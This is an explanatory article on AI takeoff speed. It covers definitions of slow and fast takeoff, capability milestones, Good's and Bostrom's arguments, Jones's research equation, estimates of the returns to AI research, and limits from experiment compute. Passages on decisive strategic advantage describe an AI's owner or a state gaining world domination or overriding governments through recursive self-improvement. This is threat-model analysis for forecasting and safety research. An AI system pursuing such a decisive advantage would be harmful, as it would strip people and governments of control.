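# Takeoff speed: how fast AI capability could grow near a decisive threshold

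## What takeoff speed measures, and which threshold counts

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence would go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them, a period called the takeoff. The idea goes back to an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, and people still disagree about whether a takeoff would last days or decades. The length matters mostly because it limits what anyone could do in the meantime. Governments could use decades to negotiate treaties and train specialists, but in a takeoff lasting days they would have to rely on preparations they had already made.

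Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, describe takeoff speed as the time between the first AI near human level and an AI that far exceeds humans in almost all areas. They also offer another end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The two end points could arrive at different times. For example, a company could have a system far beyond any human expert but use it only for its own research, leaving wages and trade unchanged. Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people measuring growth in capability while talking about growth in economic effect, or the reverse.

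Takeoff speed is also separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level. Someone can think that human-level AI is fifty years away and that takeoff will then be over within a month. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) to estimate when AI could take over AI research and development (R&D). It offers no takeoff forecast from the model.

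In practice, the two questions may still be linked. In simulations from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff, because both depend on the same assumptions about how quickly AI skills improve. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, was not sure this is right. If AI reaches the threshold late, far more computing power will be available by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

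### Three ways to state the speed

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time between two milestones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from when a machine matches an individual human adult to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", an intellect vastly beyond that of all humanity combined. He calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. A moderate takeoff would leave time to respond through existing institutions but not to build new ones.

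Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of months as fast, so one lasting six months is fast by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis that uses different milestones. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. That starting point comes well before human-level AI, so the same course of events gets a different length.

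A pace multiple does not require an end point. It is the current rate of overall AI progress divided by the historical rate, so at a multiple of 2, one year brings the progress that used to take two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the arithmetic behind the estimate. An internal index of test scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9.

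Pace multiples can also quantify the looser term "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less. A year's progress in a month is a multiple of 12. A multiple doesn't show how much progress is needed to reach superintelligence. At a steady multiple of 2, superintelligence is twenty years away if it requires forty years of progress at the ordinary pace, and one year away if it requires two.

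The third measure is economic output. The research group AI Impacts sets out a widely used test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic growth in history. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected this order because somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful AI itself.

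The test is appealing because statistical offices already measure output, but it can give odd results. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose that AI-driven business makes up 1 unit of an economy of 100 and quadruples every year, while the other 99 units stay flat. Total output is then 100, 103, 115, 163, 355. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew by the same factor every year. Output can also fail to reflect a decisive gain in capability. This problem is worse for anyone who cares more about power than prosperity, since an AI system could let its owner override governments while measured output still grew at 3%.

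In this debate, "slow" often means smooth, with no sudden jump. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time. Giving a duration alongside "slow" helps avoid this confusion.

### The candidate thresholds

A duration needs a starting line, and "human level" is too vague to serve as one. Current systems already beat people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Forecasters have therefore replaced it with milestones that have tests attached. In the order in which the forecasts usually place them, they are:

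- Automated coder: AI for which a leading company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In the AI Futures Project's exact version, the AI gets 5% of the company's computing power and must be as productive alone as the human coders would be with no AI at all.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI for which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than swap it for a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Coding is not enough for this. The AI also needs what forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
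- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.
- Decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to let its holder override all rivals. Bostrom, whose term this is, sets the bar at complete world domination.

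The usual endpoint of takeoff is superintelligence, a level beyond the top experts. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point where an AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

The measured length of a takeoff can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose an automated coder arrives in January of one year, a superhuman AI researcher the next January, and superintelligence six months after that. The takeoff lasts eighteen months if measured from the automated coder, but six if measured from the superhuman AI researcher. The two stages also have different causes. The time from coder to researcher depends on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and on how much faster coding alone can speed up research. The time from researcher to superintelligence depends on whether AI researchers improve their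 successors faster than the remaining problems get harder. A late starting point also leaves out earlier acceleration. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic came before any of these milestones, so it won't count in a takeoff measured from the superhuman AI researcher, which Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027.

Unlike the other thresholds, decisive strategic advantage depends on the rivals as well as the AI. Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the follower. In a six-month takeoff, a leader could finish before the follower began if it was a year ahead, but not if it was two months ahead. This threshold also doesn't have to be the last one reached. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as hacking long before it does so generally, and that a state might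 turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace.

The decisive threshold is the capability after which the course of events changes qualitatively. For the pace of research, the most natural threshold is the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that can do all AI research. For the balance of power, the threshold is decisive strategic advantage. The final stretch is the months or years just before and after the threshold.

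### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

Good gave a reason to expect something unusual near such a threshold. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the passage in which he calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

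Good's argument needs the process to repeat, a missing step that Ord (2026) supplies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI. Repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. If the first successor gains 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many rounds follow. The time per round matters as well. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and at that rate ten rounds take two and a half years. Good showed that a feedback loop could exist, but not that it would be fast, so his word "unquestionably" was too strong.

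Bostrom's formula, though only schematic, separates the two things that decide the matter:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. If both double, the rate of progress stays the same, but if effort quadruples while recalcitrance doubles, progress is twice as fast. A fast takeoff can therefore happen without AI research getting easier, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty.

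The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's own staff, the rest of the world, and the system itself. Bostrom calls the point at which the system's share exceeds the other two combined the crossover. Past it, most improvement comes from the system itself, and every gain adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times faster, a feedback loop too small for anyone to notice.

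Bostrom also works through a case where the loop is strong. In this case, constant human effort has been doubling an AI's capability every 18 months, with resistance falling in inverse proportion to its capability. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals the humans', so the total effort has doubled. If resistance keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18. This acceleration depends almost entirely on the assumption about resistance. If resistance is constant instead and the AI supplies all the effort, the same formula gives ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

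Bostrom thought resistance might fall, partly because a machine that had just reached human level could quickly buy more hardware and read the whole internet. A commenter in the reading group replied that developers would surely have used such easy gains on the way up. The commenter was right about the internet at least, since today's models learned from its text long before they matched experts. The guide places the weakest step earlier in the argument, in the claim that human effort alone will either produce explosive growth or soon carry the system to the crossover.

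### Measuring progress with effective compute

The formula needs a unit of progress before we can put numbers into it. AI improves because developers use more computing power (compute) and because they use it better through advances in software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the research process itself. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the compute used in training by how efficiently the algorithms use it.

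Say a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has three times as many chips to train on, and its researchers have found methods that reach the same test scores with half the compute. The new model uses 300 units, each as useful as two were before, so its effective compute is 600. Effective compute grew sixfold because chips contributed a factor of three and software a factor of two. Without the new chips, it would have doubled. A software intelligence explosion is a possible scenario in which software improvements alone keep AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed.

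In March 2025 Forethought put the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, or a sixteenfold increase in a year. The figure depends on what counts as "the same test scores". The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that measuring software efficiency requires first choosing a measure of capability, and that it is getting harder to treat training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do. A company can also use better efficiency to run more copies of the AI it already has, so more effective compute does not necessarily mean a smarter AI. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, to distinguish it from the intelligence explosion Good described.

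Even so, the unit lets us try to measure Bostrom's two quantities. Effort consists of human researchers, the AI systems working with them, and the computers both use to test ideas. Resistance is how much more effort each further doubling of software efficiency requires. If each doubling requires twice the effort of the last, the AI workforce also doubles every time efficiency does, and nothing else limits progress, then every doubling takes the same time and the pace stays level. If the required effort less than doubles each time, the takeoff accelerates, but if it more than doubles, or the new AI workers have to wait for computers, progress slows.

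## The feedback loop from AI to AI research

AI can speed up its own development through a feedback loop. A company runs many copies of a capable model to do AI research. The copies look for better software, such as new training methods, cleaner training data or cheaper ways to run a model. The company uses what they find to build a better model, which it then uses for further research. Chip design has a similar loop, since engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. But Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over a much larger share of the research than chips ever did. A company can also start using better software almost immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture.

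The automated workforce could number in the millions. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though the estimate could be perhaps ten times too high or too low.

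This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher will cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes how the first AI to match human experts might instead need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as a leading company already has. Running costs would fall as software improved, so the slow thinking would delay the large workforce without ruling it out.

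### A one-off speed-up and a lasting acceleration

A large automated workforce would speed up research just by adding researchers. Forethought put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months in early 2025, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. This one-off speed-up would happen even if the workforce never grew again.

Progress then keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which all progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the workforce keeps doubling, but the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing.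 If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows fast enough that the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

People often confuse the two effects. If a company reported that AI had made its research four times faster, this would show that the one-off speed-up was large, but not that the next model would make research faster still.

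### Jones's equation

The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady through the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept multiplying. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

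λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate.

β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep raising efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, each doubling takes that team 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as long as the one before.

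So far L could be anyone's labour. If AI does all the research, L is the computing power available to run the AI, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Substituting L = C × A into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with efficiency and progress accelerates, while a smaller λ means progress slows down. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. The derivation treats AI labour as the only research input, which leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

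r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the research effort in some field doubles every two years and efficiency doubles three times in those two years, r is 3. This makes it possible to estimate r from human research, before any AI can do the work.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, instead of the more common ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but a value of 1.3 means a much stronger loop in Ord's notation than in the more common one.

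The equation distinguishes the one-off speed-up from the lasting acceleration. Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, and efficiency has been doubling every six months when AI suddenly multiplies the research workforce by ten. Since 10^0.6 is about 4, the next doubling takes only 1.5 months. If the workforce then stays the same size, the following four doublings take 2.1, 3, 4.2 and 6 months, so the speed-up disappears within a year. If the workforce instead grows in step with efficiency, those four doublings take 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 months.

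A high r leads to runaway growth only if efficiency gains also expand the research workforce. Forethought cites estimates of r for computing hardware of about 7 over its history, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Even if these estimates are somewhat too high, they are far above the threshold. Chips improved quickly without runaway growth because people did the research, and better chips did not increase the number of researchers.

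### What different values of r would mean

Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4 months and that λ is 0.6. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| r | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Endless series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 4.8 months | 20 months | 101 months | no finite total |
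| 1 | 0.60 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 30 months | about 60 months |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 3.3 months | 0.7 months | 19 months | about 22 months |

The cases look similar at first. After one year, efficiency has risen 6-fold at r = 0.7, 9-fold at r = 1.2 and 15-fold at r = 1.9. After two years, it has risen about 20-fold at r = 0.7 and 170-fold at r = 1.2, while at r = 1.9 the formula has already reached infinity. An outside observer might therefore find it hard to tell during the first year whether a takeoff was speeding up or slowing down.

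A fizzle can also be fast in absolute terms. Forethought assumes the first doubling takes one month and ignores duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought thinks this may be roughly as fast as leading AI systems were already improving, with growth in hardware and spending included, but these systems could already do all AI research. At r = 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

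No real process will reach the infinity at the end of the series, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks one would. There must be a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, however good the software, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Speed is limited too. At r = 1.9, the twenty-sixth doubling in the series above would take less than a day, but it takes time to run experiments and to build and deploy each new model, and some problems have to be solved one after another. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested equations like Jones's on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than a doubling every month.

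The infinity also depends on the equation's exact form. Jones's equation raises A to a power, and any power above 1 gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dA/dt equals A × log A, for example, the number of doublings so far itself doubles at regular intervals. Efficiency might go 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, which is extremely fast but always finite. Nobody knows which form is right for AI research.

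An equation that eventually fails can still be accurate earlier on. Exponential growth describes the early growth of an animal population well, even though the population will eventually run out of food. Similarly, if the limits on software are thousands of times above the level of the first fully automated researchers, r could stay above 1 for most of the takeoff. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limits to lie just above human level. It also argues that the sooner AI can do all the research, the less likely it is that r will already have fallen below 1. That would be one more reason to expect a fast takeoff if such AI arrives early.

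### Estimating r from past research

The most direct estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. For results, they used existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate λ and β, starting with a wide range of possible values and giving more weight to the combinations that fitted the observed progress.

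The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be below the threshold in either field.

These ranges are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, and many combinations of λ and β can produce the same average. The values of λ average 1.40 across the three fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

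Even if the ratio is right, an inflated λ makes the projected takeoff too fast. Chan and colleagues use the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. With these values, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 37 months.

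Counting papers is also a poor way to measure research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision, but papers on vision aren't counted as language research. The true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and lower if it grew faster.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers. Since late 2022, computing spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of the research budget, which implies that total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.6 times a year and research input nearly 1.7 times, which puts r just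 under 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reaches almost the same result. It assumes that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. The result depends heavily on the figure for efficiency, and the estimates collected in the paper vary widely. In one, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training large models. In another, it grows tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.8 with the first estimate and 2.1 with the second.

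Forethought's estimate of r starts from work by the research group Epoch AI, which found a central value of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's values for related fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures exclude improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and instructions, and Forethought thinks that including them could as much as double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess was about 1 to 4. It then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because all the past progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing, which it would not be in a software intelligence explosion.

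The doubling and the halving are both judgements, and each is large enough to decide the answer. Forethought's figures don't independently support Ho and Whitfill's paper counts, because both rely on the same statistical method from Epoch. The evidence puts r close to 1, and it could be above or below. The main doubt is about a shortage of computing power for experiments, which Ho and Whitfill calculate could cut their estimates to a third and put all of them below 1.

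### When the loop starts to sustain itself

The test of whether r is above 1 applies once AI does all the research. Before that, AI can strengthen its own development while people still do much of the work, so the condition has to include how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises as AI gets more capable, and by how much more capable AI gets as software efficiency rises. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

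They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. On this scale, each doubling of effective training compute has been worth about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A gain of 4.5 points therefore has to double research effort, so each point has to add about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

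The actual gain was probably smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also depends on things other than labour.

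However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI made staff 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. The last eight points would then have added about 16% each, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop may have been sustaining itself by the end of the period, even though their 9% average suggests that it was not over the period as a whole.

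Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes the condition as a reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each person with an infectious disease goes on to infect:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, σ (sigma) is how quickly progress gets harder, and χ (chi) is the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. If AI proposes ten times as many improvements but its company can only check twice as many, χ falls. When AI does all the research and all of the benefit survives, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r. If R is above 1, the effects of each improvement build up from one round to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away.

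R can therefore pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year, σ is 0.9, and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. If R is 1.1, Burtsev's formula implies that the pace of progress rises by only about 6% in a year. No one could reliably detect that in test scores, which vary by much more from one model to the next. A company could also mistake the effect of a bigger budget for a rise in R. If it doubles its budget, it will progress faster, but R stays the same if each improvement still helps the next one by as much as before. To tell the two apart, the company would have to measure how much each new model adds to its research.

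Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold when none of them would alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined number is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that shared their advances freely went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three closed ones took 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. Burtsev chose the loop strengths for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the simulations show only that sharing could matter this much.

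### More researchers or smarter ones

In the equation that closed the loop, L = C × A, better software gives a company more AI researchers but not smarter ones. It therefore describes Ord's efficiency explosion, not the intelligence explosion Good had in mind. Even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would not have discovered much.

Ord regards the model as a lower bound. AI researchers could spend some of their time making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making them cheaper to run. This option can only speed things up, and the gain might be large, since Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

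In L = C × A, A is the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many copies the chips can support. Most estimates of r don't measure this. Ho and Whitfill measured training efficiency, which mostly lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips. Using their figures in the equation means assuming that research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, so that a model trained with twice the effective compute does the work of two of its predecessors. The loop is stronger than estimated if that model does the work of five, and weaker if it does the work of 1.2.

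Ho and Whitfill also point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. If so, r would be lower if it measured gains in intelligence rather than efficiency. Ord's lower bound therefore holds for the efficiency model, once we know the returns to making AI cheaper to run, but it doesn't guarantee that intelligence would grow as fast as the efficiency figures in the table. Those figures could describe a company that ends up with a thousand times as many researchers of much the same ability.

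## Computing power for experiments as a limit

The equation behind r treats AI labour as the only input to research. AI research also needs chips, because theory rarely predicts whether a new method will work or how much it will help. Researchers usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. The gain may be too small to confirm without measuring it. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%.

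Experiments and other research take up much of an AI company's computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024. About 10% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12%.

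Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week, and its researchers think of 1,000 a week worth running. If AI multiplies the research workforce by 100, the company has 100,000 ideas a week but can still test only 1,000. Choosing the most promising ones helps, but the other 99,000 have to wait. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, so if the number of chips is fixed, adding more AI researchers can leave fewer chips for experiments.

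### How easily labour can replace computing power

How much the extra researchers help depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In Whitfill and Wu's version, research effort is:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. F takes the place of L in Jones's equation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other and is unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

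Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L), so output is 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2. More labour can only shrink the 0.005 that labour contributes to the denominator, so output never exceeds 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 100, or 10. If σ is 2, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
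|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

The rows are almost identical when labour doubles, and differ greatly only after very large increases. This makes σ hard to measure from ordinary business data, in which the balance between labour and equipment changes slowly.

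Whitfill and Wu also work out what σ means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't stop the loop, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight, 1−γ, is above 1. With compute's weight at about two thirds, this multiplication lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r to between 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would already be producing accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

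### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations span 2014 to 2024, and each covers one company in one year. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips each company probably used, adjusted for the chips' speed.

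The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When staff get more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per employee. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by about 2%. Compute per employee shouldn't change if σ is 0.

In the baseline model, where research depends on the total amount of experiment compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, so it uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of total compute. Its estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,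 extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

The two models give different results because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies moved their spending towards chips, which suggests that chips can replace staff. But if the price of a calculation halves while frontier training runs become four times larger, an experiment that is a fixed fraction of a frontier run costs twice as much. Near-frontier experiments did become more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

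Neither estimate is reliable. The baseline model uses better data, but if it were right, adding the size of frontier runs shouldn't have changed σ. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Using a different measure of compute prices also lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

The frontier model depends on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. It also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final runs, though this category includes more than experiments. An error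 in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but companies haven't published the yearly figures needed to check this.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The best evidence would come from a company giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The problem is that if only labour doubles, the answers for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by about a tenth, as the table shows. Questions about ten or a hundred times the labour would separate the two values better, though managers have no experience of such increases.

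An experiment could also test the assumption that separates the two models. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If the methods carry over well, experiments don't need to grow as frontier training runs do. But few organisations have enough chips to include frontier-sized runs in such a test.

### Learning from smaller experiments

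Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that companies could learn what they need from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. AI developers already do this to some extent. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can make some predictions from very small training runs, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods.

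Whitfill and Wu's frontier model allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run one thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, the company can do a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed factor of a thousand doesn't change the condition for an explosion. Extrapolation removes the limit only if it keeps improving, so that the AI researchers can learn from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run this year and perhaps a millionth the size later.

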